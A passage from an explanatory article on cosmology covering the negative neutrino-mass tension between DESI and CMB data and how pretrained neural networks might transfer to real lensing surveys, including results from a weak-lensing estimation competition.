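- **Curved space.** Pulido-Hernández and Cervantes-Cota found that allowing for curvature reduced the disagreement from 2.59σ to 1.17σ, with a preferred mass of −0.011 eV. When they let dark energy vary too, the preferred mass fell to −0.07 eV. The disagreement stayed small only because the uncertainty had doubled.

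Better data may distinguish between some of these explanations. Ge and colleagues split neutrino mass into two parameters, one for its effect on cosmic distances and one for its effect on the growth of structure. Current data give −0.07 ± 0.10 eV from distances and about −0.13 ± 0.11 eV from growth, so the two agree. They forecast that, with future data, a wrong model of dark energy would shift the distance value by 3.1 to 4.2σ and the growth value by much less. Underestimating the scattering of CMB light would mainly shift the growth value.

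The dispute shows how a network like the one in the study could hide a problem in real data, with or without pretraining. The lowest neutrino mass it can output is 0.01 eV, so data best fit by a negative mass would just produce a very low estimate. Researchers could fix this by widening the output range and training on artificial spectra with the neutrino effect reversed. An anomaly test on a single survey might not help, because DESI and the CMB each fit ΛCDM reasonably well, and the discrepancy appears only when cosmologists compare them.

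### From simulated boxes to survey data

Krishnaraj and colleagues expect transfer to be easier with galaxy clustering and lensing, which are less sensitive to neutrino mass, but there would also be less of a neutrino signal to detect.

Lee reports that the team next plans to include uncertainties in galaxy formation, survey masks and noise. Each could change how well transfer works:

- **Galaxy formation** also reduces small-scale clumping, so a network would have to separate its effect from those of massive neutrinos and a low σ8.
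- **Masks** mark the parts of the sky that a survey did not observe or cannot use, such as areas around bright stars. Gaps in a map mix waves of different lengths, so some of the small-scale confusion could spread to larger scales.
- **Noise** is worst on small scales. It could reduce negative transfer by drowning out the features that mislead the pretrained network, but it would drown out part of the neutrino signal too.

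The lensing competition already includes simplified versions of all three. Its noise, for example, comes from the fact that galaxies have different shapes even without lensing. The error in each pixel is

σ = 0.4 / √(2 × 30 × 4) ≈ 0.026

where 0.4 is the typical size of those differences, 30 is the number of galaxies per square arcminute and 4 is the pixel's area. The organizers chose this level to match upcoming surveys by Euclid and the Rubin Observatory.

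The estimation phase ended in November 2025, and Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe its final results in a second paper with the same main title. Entrants estimated Ωm, a version of σ8 adjusted for the amount of matter, and the uncertainty in each. If those uncertainties are right, the stated range should contain the true value about 68 percent of the time. The leading entries' ranges contained it between 65 and 72 percent of the time, including on ten universes whose parameters were not in the training set.

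The team that came second overall in the competition generated 100,000 quick approximate maps, corrected them to look more like the competition's simulations, pretrained a network on them and then fine-tuned it. A network pretrained on the uncorrected maps scored below −20 on the competition's simulations, compared with 11.66 for the team's best network (higher is better).

These results are encouraging for measuring standard parameters in realistic data, but they don't show that pretraining is safe for new physics. Every universe in the estimation phase followed ΛCDM, and the organizers produced the training and test maps with the same programs. They also left out several complications of real surveys, such as the way neighboring galaxies tend to align even without lensing.
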